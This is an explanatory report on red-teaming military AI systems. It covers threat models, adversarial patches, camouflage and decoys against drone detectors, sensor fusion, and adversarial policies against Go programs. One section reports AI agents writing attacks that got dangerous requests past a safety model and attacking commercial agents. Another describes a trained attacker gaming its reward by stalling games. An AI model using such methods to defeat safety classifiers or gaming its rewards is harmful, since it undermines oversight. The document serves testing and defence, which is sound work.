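The red team works from these entries. It gets a working drone to experiment with but not the detector's parameters. A pattern that needs a crane to install doesn't count, even if it defeats the detector every time. Without the entry on what the threat model leaves out, a reader might assume that somebody had tested the network.

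Testers can then change one entry in the threat model and repeat the trial. Suppose attacks succeed 20% of the time under the original threat model and 80% once the red team has the parameters. The army would then know that the drone's security depends heavily on keeping those parameters secret, and it could ask how well the supplier guards them. If the success rate barely changed, secrecy would add little protection.

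Some of the entries will be guesses. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking whether the enemy wants to interfere with the mission, what it could plausibly do, what that would cost the enemy, and what a countermeasure would cost the defender. Intelligence staff can answer most of these questions better than software engineers can.

### Eight points of attack

The access entry is the easiest to leave incomplete, because an enemy might reach many parts of a military AI system. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a presentation by the programme's manager, traces a typical system from its sensors through data storage and training to the working model, and its diagram marks eight points of attack. The examples below apply these points to the invented drone.

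| Point of attack | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. The scene where developers gather training data | The enemy parks launchers among farm machinery, so the people labelling the footage mistake them for tractors |
| 2. The sensors | A laser dazzles the camera |
| 3. The feed from the sensors to the data store | Interference corrupts footage on its way to the archive |
| 4. The database | An intruder relabels pictures of launchers as lorries |
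| 5. The model itself | An insider at the supplier alters the parameters |
| 6. The feed to the working model | Malicious software on the drone drops frames before the detector receives them |
| 7. The model's answers | Engineers show a captured drone thousands of pictures and use its answers to build a surrogate model |
| 8. The scene in front of the fielded system | A crew covers the launcher with an adversarial patch, or displays the trigger for a backdoor |

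The battalion in the example can dazzle the camera, probe the drone it has captured and change what the launcher looks like. A foreign intelligence service might prefer to attack the database or the supplier. Testers who receive only the finished drone cannot observe tampering with the training data, so they need the developer's records as well as range tests.

Bastian distinguishes how an attack is carried out from what it affects. Radio interference that makes a model mislabel a vehicle is a form of electronic warfare, but SABER covers it because it affects the AI. SABER excludes malware that an AI program wrote to shut down an ordinary server, because the system affected is conventional. Researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, so his diagram doesn't establish how many of the eight points an enemy would bother to attack.

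### RAND's 2022 study

RAND's researchers suspected that much of the academic work on adversarial attacks had little to do with war. They imagined a near-future conflict in which one side searches for a valuable enemy asset using cameras, imaging radar and intercepted radio signals. AI scans all three, a fusion system combines the results, and people check the positive detections. The researchers assumed that the enemy had to hide the asset by physical means, since an enemy inside the computer network could launch more destructive attacks.

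#### What knowledge is worth

Their first experiment measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the model. They trained a simple classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, until it labelled 73% of clean pictures correctly. Then they simulated five attackers. One had full knowledge of the model and used it to compute changes to the pictures. The other four built surrogate models from whatever they had.

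| What the attacker had | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, training data and architecture | 65 | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 63 | 10% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| None of these | 55 | 18% |

Complete ignorance reduced the attack's effect by only 10 of the 65 points. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common categories, so random guessing would score 10%, and the classifier did not do much better than that even under the black-box attack. When Zhang and colleagues blurred the black-box attacker's training pictures to make them less like the defender's, accuracy rose only to 20%.

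The attackers had some advantages a real enemy would lack. All five could alter every pixel digitally, which nobody can do to a drone's camera from the ground. Zhang and colleagues also suspected that CIFAR-10 pictures are so alike that the ignorant attacker ended up with a close copy of the target. They recommended repeating the experiment on models the military uses.

They also tried two defences. The first divided the training data among three models and kept two in reserve in case a spy stole the first. But each model had less data to learn from, and accuracy under the black-box attack fell to between 10% and 12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. The second defence shuffled each picture's pixels in a way the attacker could not easily copy. This weakened the attacks but lowered the model's ordinary accuracy by 20%.

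#### A Jeep in the desert

The researchers then drove a Jeep through desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They fixed printed patches to the vehicle and laid others along its route. The patches came from an attacker with full knowledge of three detectors, and in digital tests they cut detection almost to zero on all three.

The patches were much less effective outdoors. From about 100 feet, they made detectors identify the Jeep as two separate objects. Above that height they stopped working, because the camera could no longer make out the pattern. The researchers estimated that hiding something from aircraft at realistic distances would take a patch at least the size of a football field, which is too big for a moving vehicle.

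The detectors were not well suited to the trial. None had a category for Jeeps, two had not been trained on desert scenes, and one often classified the Jeep as a building even without a patch. All three still located the unpatched Jeep in most frames.

Zhang and colleagues calculated that a patch that worked on 99% of frames would still let the detector identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. Video at 30 frames a second produces 100 frames in that time. The calculation is somewhat doubtful because it assumes, as a note in the study acknowledges, that errors in different frames are unrelated. Neighbouring frames look nearly identical, so a patch that works on one will probably work on the next, and the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer.

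#### Radar and intercepted speech

Synthetic aperture radar makes images from radio echoes and works at night and through vegetation. The researchers simulated foot-wide corner reflectors, metal shapes that bounce radar back to its source, and added them to vehicles in radar images. The detector's score for finding and naming vehicles fell from 57 to 32 out of 100. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect.

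Retraining the detector on pictures with reflectors brought the score back to 56. The reflectors' bright spots would also show an analyst where to look. An enemy with a suitable transmitter could insert false objects that deceive people as well as software, so it would gain little by targeting only the AI. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI added no practical weakness to radar, though they did not test larger reflectors.

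A program that identified Mandarin speakers in intercepted speech was right 82% of the time. An adversarial attack that added barely audible noise reduced its accuracy to 70%, while ordinary static reduced it to 56% and lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32%. The two cruder methods did more damage and needed fewer resources, but a defender could detect them more easily.

That comparison put the adversarial attack at a disadvantage, because its inventors had designed it to fool transcription software, not to disguise a speaker. When used for its intended purpose, it made a program transcribe "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward", but it stopped working when the audio was played aloud and sent by radio. By then, however, other researchers had reported a black-box method that fooled speaker recognition over the air 70% to 100% of the time in quiet rooms, and Zhang and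 colleagues accepted that attacks on speech systems might soon matter in practice.

#### Several sensors at once

A patch designed to fool a camera doesn't affect a radar, so the researchers expected a combination of sensors to defeat most of these attacks. They didn't test this, but instead studied a 2018 accident in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian even though it had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

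Two of the three sensor systems failed to identify the woman correctly as she crossed the road with her bicycle, so a majority vote would have failed too. The software also changed its classification of her at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded its record of her movement each time. Zhang and colleagues recommended that fusion software keep tracking an object even when its label changes. The accident involved no attacker, but it shows that different sensors can fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates can underestimate the chance of a joint failure.

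#### The sceptical conclusion

Overall, RAND found that attacks designed to hide objects posed less risk to the US military than academic research implied. Such attacks require a lot of knowledge and are hard to carry out, and cheaper methods of concealment are often more effective. In the hypothetical drone example, the battalion might do better to use camouflage netting and tree cover.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that this conclusion is limited because they tested only a few combinations of model and attack, and left out attacks through computer networks. They also left out decoys, because of limited time and money and their sponsor's preference.

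### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument about cost in commercial security. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found no evidence of a real attack that used adversarial examples or gradients. They also studied the commercial detector of fraudulent web pages described earlier, which attackers evaded by cropping and blurring images.

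Their explanation is that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, and academic work rarely measures cost. They found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time. Papers on attacks usually counted queries instead.

Ranking attackers by how few queries they need can be misleading, because an attacker that uses fewer queries may take longer. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of web pages instead of an optimisation program. A real attacker should choose between their approaches according to whether queries or time are scarcer, and an enemy that has captured a drone can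 query it many times.

Apruzzese and colleagues also want threat models to describe the whole system. Facebook's spam filter has several layers, each of which mixes machine learning with other techniques. The outer layers block mass probing, and the sender gets no immediate verdict to learn from. An attack that beats a model in the laboratory may never reach that model in a deployed system. Smith and Ingram, of the US government's Sandia laboratory, add that if attackers can get into the computers, tampering with the AI through ordinary hacking is often more practical than computing gradients.

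The evidence that real attackers avoid gradients is weaker than the slogan suggests. Apruzzese and colleagues end their own slides by asking whether real attackers compute gradients and answering, "We cannot prove it (yet)." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for software that detects network intrusions, but it relies on the earlier work rather than a new search. Public databases are also a poor place to look for military attacks, because an army may never notice that its detector missed a launcher and has good reason to keep quiet if it does.

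*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker can search by trial and error anyway. The battalion's engineers could do this with a captured drone, nets and paint.

### Where the sceptical case is weak

In RAND's study, a black-box attacker who knew neither the architecture nor the training data still cut the classifier's accuracy by 55 points, so an enemy may not need inside knowledge. The main obstacle was physical, because the patches stopped working once the camera was too far away to see the pattern. The study therefore doesn't justify relying on secrecy, although Zhang and colleagues do recommend protecting parameters and training data because each missing piece makes the enemy's work harder.

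Leaving out decoys matters more. A decoy can be an ordinary inflatable with no computed pattern, large enough to see from any height at which the real vehicle is visible. Zhang and colleagues recognised that false detections could overwhelm the people checking them and force them to ignore the AI. But their conclusion covers only an enemy who wants to hide, and it would be a mistake to apply it to one who wants the AI's users to waste missiles or stop trusting it.

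The argument from cost is also partly out of date. In 2022, designing an attack required specialists, and there were few of them. AI agents can now do some of that work.

### AI as the attacker's tool

*AutoAdvExBench* measures how well agents defeat published defences for image models. Carlini and colleagues collected 51 implementations of these defences, gave an agent the paper and code for each one, and asked for images that would defeat it. The best score rose from 21% in March 2025 to 37% in the version presented that July, for which they combined several agents.

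Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13% of the real defences, and the later Claude Opus 4 broke 30%. On simplified versions written for teaching, the two models scored 75% and 79%, so a tester who used only those exercises would have missed most of the improvement. Published attacks had already broken some of the defences, and an agent might have seen those attacks in training. But in the March experiments, giving agents the relevant attack paper did not significantly raise their success rate.

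In another *Claudini* experiment, the attack algorithms that agents wrote got up to 80% of a set of dangerous requests past a safety model, compared with at most 50% for existing algorithms. Like the attackers in *AutoAdvExBench*, these agents had full knowledge of their target.

*Agent Hacks Agents* (July 2026) tested an automated researcher against AI agents in commercial use. The researcher looked for weaknesses, worked out the general idea behind each one, and used those ideas to attack new cases. With one attempt per case, it succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best competing search method. Some of that lead may come from the underlying models, since the automated researcher ran on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 and its competitors ran on Qwen 3.7 Max. On one set of tests, attacks that were already public did about as well.

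Nasr and colleagues noted that human experts still find attacks that automated methods miss. A cautious threat model would therefore assume that the enemy has a few experts using good AI tools.

All these measurements concern digital attacks. None of the agents had to print a pattern, attach it to a vehicle and make it work from 400 feet, the distance at which RAND's patches failed. An enemy who can design patterns with less effort can try many more of them, but each one is still as hard for a distant camera to see.

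AI may also shorten the time an enemy needs to adapt. On April 27, 2026, the US Army held a half-day tabletop exercise, a discussion of an imagined crisis, with executives from 14 technology companies. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes a scenario set in the Indo-Pacific in which an adversary used AI to attack Army networks continuously and faster than human defenders could respond. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, told Breaking Defense and other reporters that the attacks "continuously adapted to the Army's defensive posture". Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reported that much of the discussion was about how newer AI models speed up the discovery of software weaknesses.

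The exercise involved no live attack, and the imagined targets were networks, not military AI models. In Bastian's terms, AI was the route and the effect was conventional. The exercise is useful here mainly as evidence of what the Army now expects from an opponent. By October, Army Cyber Command was also developing AI agents itself to defend and attack networks, with people checking their work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). A capable enemy was probably doing the same.

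In 2022 Zhang and colleagues expected defenders to need days to weeks to develop a countermeasure after noticing an attack, and weeks more to train people to use it. An opponent who changes a digital attack every few hours could replace it before the countermeasure is ready. The rocket battalion is slower, because someone has to paint each new net and drive it to the launcher. Its threat model allows a week for each revision, but if an agent can use the captured drone to redesign the pattern overnight, two or three days would be a safer figure.

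## Testing sensors and image recognition against physical deception

The red team has to test the reconnaissance drone in that threat model by putting nets, patterns and decoys in front of its cameras, as the rocket battalion would. Outdoor trials are slow and expensive, so testers usually develop designs on a computer, try the best ones in a simulated scene, print or paint those that still work, and then take them outside. A design that does well at one step can do badly at the next.

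### The attack on a computer

The red team collects pictures of vehicles and uses software to paste a pattern onto each one. It then searches for the pattern that causes the greatest average error over many viewing conditions:

p* = argmax E[loss(f(c(x, p, t)), y)], for p in A

Here p is a pattern, and A is the set of patterns the enemy could make with its printers, paint and budget. The picture is x, and t is a set of randomly drawn viewing conditions, such as distance, angle and brightness. The function c pastes the pattern onto the vehicle as it would look under those conditions, f is the detector, and y is the correct answer. The loss measures the error on a continuous scale, for instance by how far the detector's confidence has dropped. E averages the loss over pictures and conditions, and argmax selects p*, the pattern with the highest average.

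The software starts with a random pattern. It then randomly selects a picture and a set of conditions, runs the detector, and uses the gradient to adjust the pattern's colours slightly, repeating these steps thousands of times. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation. They usually add penalties for colours that a printer can't reproduce and for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

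The earlier worst-case formula let the attacker choose a new change for every picture. Here one pattern has to work in all of them, because a crew can't repaint a launcher each time the drone turns. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured how much this constraint weakens attacks on a program that outlines vehicles in aerial pictures. In 24 simulated scenes, a separate two-metre decal for each scene defeated the program every time, while a single decal for all vehicles defeated it in 10.

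Over a much larger set of views, the single decal succeeded 12.7% of the time and a plain grey square of the same size 8.2%, so much of the effect may come from covering part of the roof. But an ordinary, unoptimised printed design succeeded only 0.1% of the time. How effective the decal appears depends on what it is compared with, so a red team should use more than one comparison.

The choice of score can also change which attack looks stronger. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, optimised patches with and without simulated rain, snow and fog. In all six comparisons, the patches made without weather caused a larger fall in the detector's confidence, while those made with weather caused a larger fall in average precision, a detection score that combines precision and recall. Woo and Lee's conclusion that simulating weather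 doesn't help the attacker therefore depends on the confidence measure. Average precision is closer to the battalion's goal of keeping a box off the operator's screen.

A digital attack leaves out the printer, the lens and the shape of the vehicle.

### The simulated scene

A simulator wraps the pattern around a three-dimensional model of the vehicle and renders it from any position. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, did this with an Audi and tested whether a self-driving system with six cameras could detect it. When the car had ordinary paint, the system's average precision was 0.618 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the scores when the car was camouflaged, with 40 views for each combination of distance and direction. Lower scores mean better concealment.

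| Distance | Average of six directions | Best direction for the attacker | Worst direction for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.157 | 0.005 | 0.278 |
| 15 m | 0.310 | 0.129 | 0.641 |
| 25 m | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.468 |
| 40 m | 0.211 | 0.001 | 0.376 |

At 15 metres the camouflage halved the average score, but from one direction it had no effect. A tester who reported only the average would miss both this exception and the directions from which the camouflage hid the car almost completely.

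Lyu and colleagues attribute the low scores at 40 metres partly to the detector, which gets worse at long range anyway. Testers therefore need an unpainted vehicle for comparison at every distance and angle. In simulations for *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), an unpainted car scored 0.98 at ground level but only 0.45 from 60 degrees above. A car in one older camouflage also scored 0.45 at that angle. Without the unpainted car's score, a tester would have attributed the detector's weakness to the paint.

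Simulations can also help testers decide where to fly. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that most earlier camouflages worked well on a vehicle's front, rear and roof but much less well from the side at ground level. A drone flying high sees mainly the roof, so its testers should add some low passes from the side.

However, the detector may perform poorly on the simulator's images because they differ from those it was trained on. Before Lyu and colleagues adapted their main model to simulated images, it scored only 0.309 on the unpainted car, half its later score. Simulators also simplify the world. The virtual city that Shrestha and colleagues used had no motion blur and only clear weather.

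### Printing and painting

Many patterns that fool a detector on a screen fail when printed. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, made patches for five objects, including a car and a stop sign, and tested them on two detectors. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch and 0.66 with a digital one, but 0.90 with the same patch in print, even though the team used a $35,000 printer and put the camera half a metre away. Almost every pixel of the printed patches differed from the original. The camera also added noise. When the team photographed an unchanged laboratory scene 30 seconds apart, 78% of the pixels differed.

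Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found that the colours came out 46% less vivid. They then redesigned their decal using only colours the printer could produce. The new decal was more effective against three of six outlining programs but less effective against two of four detectors, so a tester can't assume that printing always weakens an attack by a fixed amount.

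Distance removes detail as well. If each camera pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, a two-metre decal is about 36 pixels wide, and detail smaller than a pixel blurs away. A red team with access to the drone can avoid some of these losses by adjusting the pattern on the real object while viewing it through the drone's camera. Biton and colleagues did this with a projector, which worked under some conditions but needed a stationary target and a suitable surface.

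Scale models make trials of printed camouflage cheaper. An object's size in a picture is proportional to its length divided by its distance, so a 1:24 model at 50 centimetres fills as many pixels as a full-size car at 12 metres. *R-PGA* (2026) describes a trial with a model of that scale and about 1,200 photographs of each camouflage. An older pattern called GCAC cut the detector's score from about 0.91 to 0.23 in normal light, but only to 0.64 in strong light and 0.82 in low light, so a test in normal light alone would have badly overrated it.

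A small trial can also miss an attack that works. Shrestha and colleagues put printed decals on die-cast vehicles, and the attack failed in all 21 attempts. With 95% confidence, the true success rate is at most 13.3%, so the result doesn't rule out the 12.1% they had measured in simulation. A decal that worked 12.1% of the time would fail 21 times in a row in about 7% of such trials.

### Outdoor trials

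Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known flight trial, reported in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They printed patches for three cars and filmed the cars from about 40 metres above a street and 60 metres above a car park. They knew the detector's parameters and had optimised the patches on pictures of the same two places.

On a screen, strips laid around the car lowered the detector's confidence by 81%, compared with 71% for a patch on its roof. Outdoors, the patch worked better. On the street, it lowered confidence by 66% to 80%, while the strips lowered it by 57% for a grey car and only 25% for a white one. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in placing the strips spoil their effect, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. In the car park, the patch's effect ranged from 25% to 79% depending on the car and the light. Motion mattered less,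 with the patch lowering confidence in the grey car by 75% when it was parked in the sun and 66% when it was moving.

These reductions probably overstate the value of the optimisation. Random patterns had lowered confidence by 22% to 51% in on-screen tests, but the team didn't print any for comparison outdoors. Even when confidence is lower, the car may still appear on the operator's screen.

The patches still had an effect from a height of 60 metres, whereas RAND's stopped working at about 30. The two tests used different cameras, patterns and detectors, so height alone is a poor basis for comparing them. Test reports should state how much ground each pixel covers.

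Covering the whole vehicle can help the attacker. Lyu and colleagues wrapped a full-size Audi in their camouflage and collected 150 samples each for the new pattern, ordinary paint, and an older camouflage called CNCA, at various distances and angles. Their pattern hid the car from four models in 42% to 64% of the cases where the model had found it in ordinary paint, compared with 29% to 43% for CNCA. The team pooled all distances and angles, and filmed from camera positions like those on a self-driving car, so the results don't show what a drone would see.

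Trials on people also suggest that full coverage works better than a patch. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports that camouflage clothing evaded a person detector more than 90% of the time from most directions. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) reports that, in harder trials, flat printed patches failed in most positions and rotations.

For the reconnaissance drone, four distances, six directions, three light levels, three kinds of weather and two states of motion make 432 combinations, and each test must be repeated with an unpainted launcher for comparison. Few armies could afford to test them all. Testers can draw some combinations at random to estimate average performance and let the red team choose the rest, since the battalion would also choose when and where to move.

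Testers should count each 20-minute attempt as one trial, because the threat model defines success as 20 minutes without a correct bounding box. They should not count each frame separately, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and so are repeated views of one parked car. Du and colleagues filmed 4,699 frames of patched cars on the street, but at 25 frames a second that is about three minutes of video.

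### Striped trucks and tyres on wings

In late May 2026, pro-Russian bloggers began sharing photographs from Ukraine of Russian military trucks painted with bold black-and-white stripes. Khomenko, in *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, cites a report of a striped KamAZ truck on May 30. By June 1, Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, had described two patterns on KamAZ and Ural trucks, roughly straight stripes and leaf-like swirls. The paint covered even the wheels and tyres.

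The apparent target was the Hornet, a cheap US-made attack drone that Ukraine was using against supply trucks up to 200 kilometres behind the front. According to RFE/RL, AI may flag an object, an operator selects it, and the drone then dives on it without further steering, so one person could supervise several drones. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian summary of a Telegraph report, says the targeting software learned from thousands of hours of footage of Russian vehicles.

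Todd Humphreys, an AI and aerospace expert at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that the paint makes a truck unlike anything in the training data. Engineers would need thousands of pictures of painted trucks to retrain the model, and then the Russians could repaint the trucks in a new pattern. The swirls appeared within days of the stripes, probably too soon to be a response to retraining, but they show how quickly a crew can change the pattern. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian government programme for military technology, said that Russian forces were "continuously testing new camouflage, and we are continuously adapting too", but gave no details.

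Many observers doubted that the paint would work. UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* cites Ukrainian analysts who point out that navies used such "dazzle" patterns in the First World War to mislead optical rangefinders, and that machine vision works differently. That is true, but Humphreys's explanation doesn't depend on rangefinders. A stronger objection is that a person can easily recognise a striped truck, and Brave1 says a human authorises every strike. The paint would then help mainly during the search, if the AI failed to flag the truck and a busy operator never looked at it. Newdick adds that engineers could train drones to search for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

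Neither side has published figures that would settle the matter. A monitoring group cited by Vesti.bg located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May, but that count doesn't show how many trucks got through or how many had stripes. A controlled test would send plain, striped and swirled trucks down the same road and record how often the AI flagged each kind, and how often the operator noticed those it missed.

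Russia had tried something similar with aircraft. From about August 2023, photographs showed bombers with old tyres laid across their wings. The War Zone, the site that published Newdick's article, suggested that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles and drones that compare images from their sensors with a stored image. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings, though she gave no failure rate.

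### Decoys

An enemy can also give the detector something false to find. RFE/RL reports that Russia has painted the outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete. Sometimes the system fails without any deception. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

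Suppose the battalion has 10 launchers and sets out 40 inflatable copies. The drone's detector draws a box around 90% of the launchers and 60% of the copies, so the operator sees 33 boxes, only 9 of which contain launchers. If the army fires at 10 boxes chosen at random, it will hit about three launchers and waste about seven rounds on copies.

Engineers could make the detector stricter. If it then marks 20% of the copies and 70% of the launchers, the operator sees 15 boxes, of which 7 are real. But the detector now misses three launchers instead of one, even before the battalion puts up a net. Testers should therefore run decoys and concealment in the same trial and with the same detector settings. Otherwise the developer could pass both tests by using a strict setting for decoys and a lenient one for concealment.

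The trial also needs plain boxes and wrecked vehicles about the size of the launcher. If the detector marks those as often as it marks the inflatables, the battalion doesn't need to buy inflatables.

### Cameras, thermal imaging and radar together

A pattern that changes only colour may have little effect on radar or on a thermal camera, which records heat. In Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, a reprint of a France 24 article, the researcher Branka Marijan says the stripes would offer very little protection from a drone that relies mainly on thermal imaging. Nick Reynolds, of the British think tank RUSI, says the result also depends on how the drone combines its sensors and whether the paint reduces heat.

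The rule for combining sensors can matter as much as the sensors themselves. Suppose a net hides a launcher from the ordinary camera 80% of the time and from the thermal camera 10% of the time, while an inflatable decoy fools the ordinary camera 90% of the time and the thermal camera 20% of the time. If the cameras fail independently, the results are as follows.

| The system draws a box when | Launcher stays hidden | Decoy gets a box |
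|---|---|---|
| Either camera detects a launcher | 8% | 92% |
| Both cameras detect a launcher | 82% | 18% |

The lenient rule makes it difficult to hide from the drone but easy to fool it with decoys, and the strict rule does the opposite. A developer who says that a second sensor makes the drone "more robust" should specify which attack it is more robust against.

An enemy facing both visible-light and thermal cameras won't keep using a net and a decoy designed to fool only one of them, so the red team should build objects to defeat both, such as a net over insulating material, or an inflatable decoy with a heater inside and metal reflectors for radar. The team should test each object against every sensor separately and then against the whole system.

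The red team should also attack the step that merges the data. The system that Lyu and colleagues attacked combines images from six cameras into one overhead map before it looks for vehicles. When they optimised a pattern to lower the final detection scores, the car's average precision fell only from 0.618 to 0.564. It fell to 0.191 when they optimised the pattern to make the area of the map around the car look as it would with no car there. The experiment used only ordinary cameras, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on heat sensors or radar, but a system that merges different sensors in a similar way should be tested the same way.

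The battalion can also take one sensor away. It has lasers that can dazzle the ordinary camera, and testers should find out whether the system then warns the operator, stops drawing boxes, or relies on the thermal camera alone without a warning. If it relies on the thermal camera, the enemy only has to hide its heat. The battalion could also wait until dusk, when a vehicle with a cold engine may be about as warm as the ground around it.

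### When the enemy repaints faster than engineers retrain

Retraining can work very well against a pattern that engineers have already seen. Lyu and colleagues retrained their models on 500 simulated samples of the camouflage, and the main model's score rose from 0.191 to 0.615, almost the same as for ordinary paint. A smaller model's score rose only from 0.285 to 0.479, compared with 0.721 for ordinary paint. Simpler remedies did little, and heavy image compression made the camouflage more effective, lowering the main model's score to 0.113. However, the models were retrained and retested on the same pattern, which had taken only about 20 hours to design on one graphics processor.

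Suppose a detector finds 90% of trucks in familiar paint and 40% in a new pattern. The army needs ten days to update it: two to notice that the detector is missing trucks, four to collect pictures, one to label them and retrain the model, and three to test the update and install it on every drone. If the enemy repaints every seven days, each update arrives after the pattern has changed again, and the detector still finds only 40% of the trucks.

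If an update takes U days and the enemy repaints every R days, where R is longer than U, average detection is (40% × U + 90% × (R − U)) / R. Cutting the update from ten days to four raises the average to 61% against an enemy that repaints weekly. Faster computers alone won't shorten the update that much, because training takes less than one of the ten days.

The army might do better by training on hundreds of invented patterns before the enemy uses any of them. If that raised detection of unfamiliar patterns from 40% to 70%, the army would be better off than with four-day updates, even if it never retrained in time. To check whether it does, testers should keep several patterns out of the training data and let the red team design new ones after training ends.

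Testers should also run each update on civilian traffic. Marijan warns that a model trained too aggressively on one pattern may flag things that merely look similar, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle. An enemy that notices this could paint the stripes on decoys instead of its trucks, so that the model flags the decoys.

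## Testing autonomous decisions by training an opponent against them

Paint and decoys mislead a system's sensors, but an enemy can also beat a system that perceives everything correctly. Suppose the army lets its reconnaissance drone choose its own route, and the drone follows any truck it finds for as long as the truck keeps moving. The rocket battalion could send an ordinary truck north whenever a launcher needs to cross the road further south. The launcher would get across while the drone followed the truck, even though the drone had recognised the truck correctly and its software had run as designed.

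The flaw is in the drone's policy, its rule for choosing what to do next. Researchers look for flaws in a policy by training a second one solely to beat it. The second policy can drive trucks, fly aircraft or place pieces on a board, as any opponent could, but it can't interfere with the first system's sensors or software.

### Best response and exploitability

Call the drone's policy π, and let a be any policy the battalion could follow. U(a, π) is the battalion's average payoff when the two meet, for example the share of launchers that cross unseen. The best response is the policy with the highest payoff against this particular drone, and exploitability compares that payoff with the result of optimal play:

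BR(π) = argmax U(a, π), for a in all the policies open to the battalion

exploitability of π = U(BR(π), π) − v

Here v is the battalion's average payoff if both sides play as well as possible. Suppose a perfect patrol policy would let no more than 30% of launchers across, however the battalion drove. If the best response to the drone's actual policy gets 75% across, the drone's exploitability is 45 percentage points.

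Testers can rarely find the best response. Wang, Gleave and colleagues note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that it can be calculated exactly in some small games but not in Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions. Testers therefore train an attacker, a′, and measure its payoff, U(a′, π). The best response does at least as well by definition, so U(a′, π) ≤ U(BR(π), π), and the measured payoff minus v is only a lower bound on exploitability. If the trained attacker gets 60% of launchers across, the drone's exploitability is at least 30 points. If it gets 30% across, the test shows only that exploitability is at least zero, which is true of every policy.

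In Go, v is 50% if the players take each colour equally often. In most military scenarios the two sides have different equipment and goals, and nobody knows v. Testers can then report the attacker's raw success rate next to that of a simple reference opponent, such as a driver who picks roads at random. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses such a baseline in chess, comparing attackers that choose their legal moves carefully with one that chooses them at random.

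### How to train an attacker

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. They try to surround territory and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, then searches ahead. Researchers measure the size of this search in visits, roughly the number of future positions KataGo examines before each move.

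The first step is to freeze a copy of the system so that the attacker trains against one fixed policy. Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its parameters or use its gradients. Anyone with a working copy of a system may be able to get this intermediate, or grey-box, access. The attacker searches ahead, using the frozen network to predict KataGo's replies.

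Testers must then choose a reward, and a careless choice can ruin the test. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) describe an attacker that learned to drag games out to the 900-move limit, when the software scored the board as it stood. They worried that it was stalling in positions that looked like wins only because the game had stopped early. When they counted such games as losses, the share that reached the limit fell from 59% to 22%. It fell to zero when they penalized these games more heavily than any ordinary loss. If testers reward the battalion's attacker only for keeping a launcher unseen for 20 minutes, it will learn to leave the launcher in a garage. The reward should require the launcher to arrive, fire and leave, as the threat model does.

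The attacker's starting point affects which flaws it finds. Wang and colleagues started theirs from random parameters, partly to encourage exploration. Tseng and colleagues report that an attacker that started as a copy of KataGo's network made no progress in 50 million training steps. But a random player almost never beats KataGo, so it has few wins to learn from. Wang and colleagues first trained their attacker against early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, they moved it to a harder opponent, first through stronger versions and then through versions with more search.

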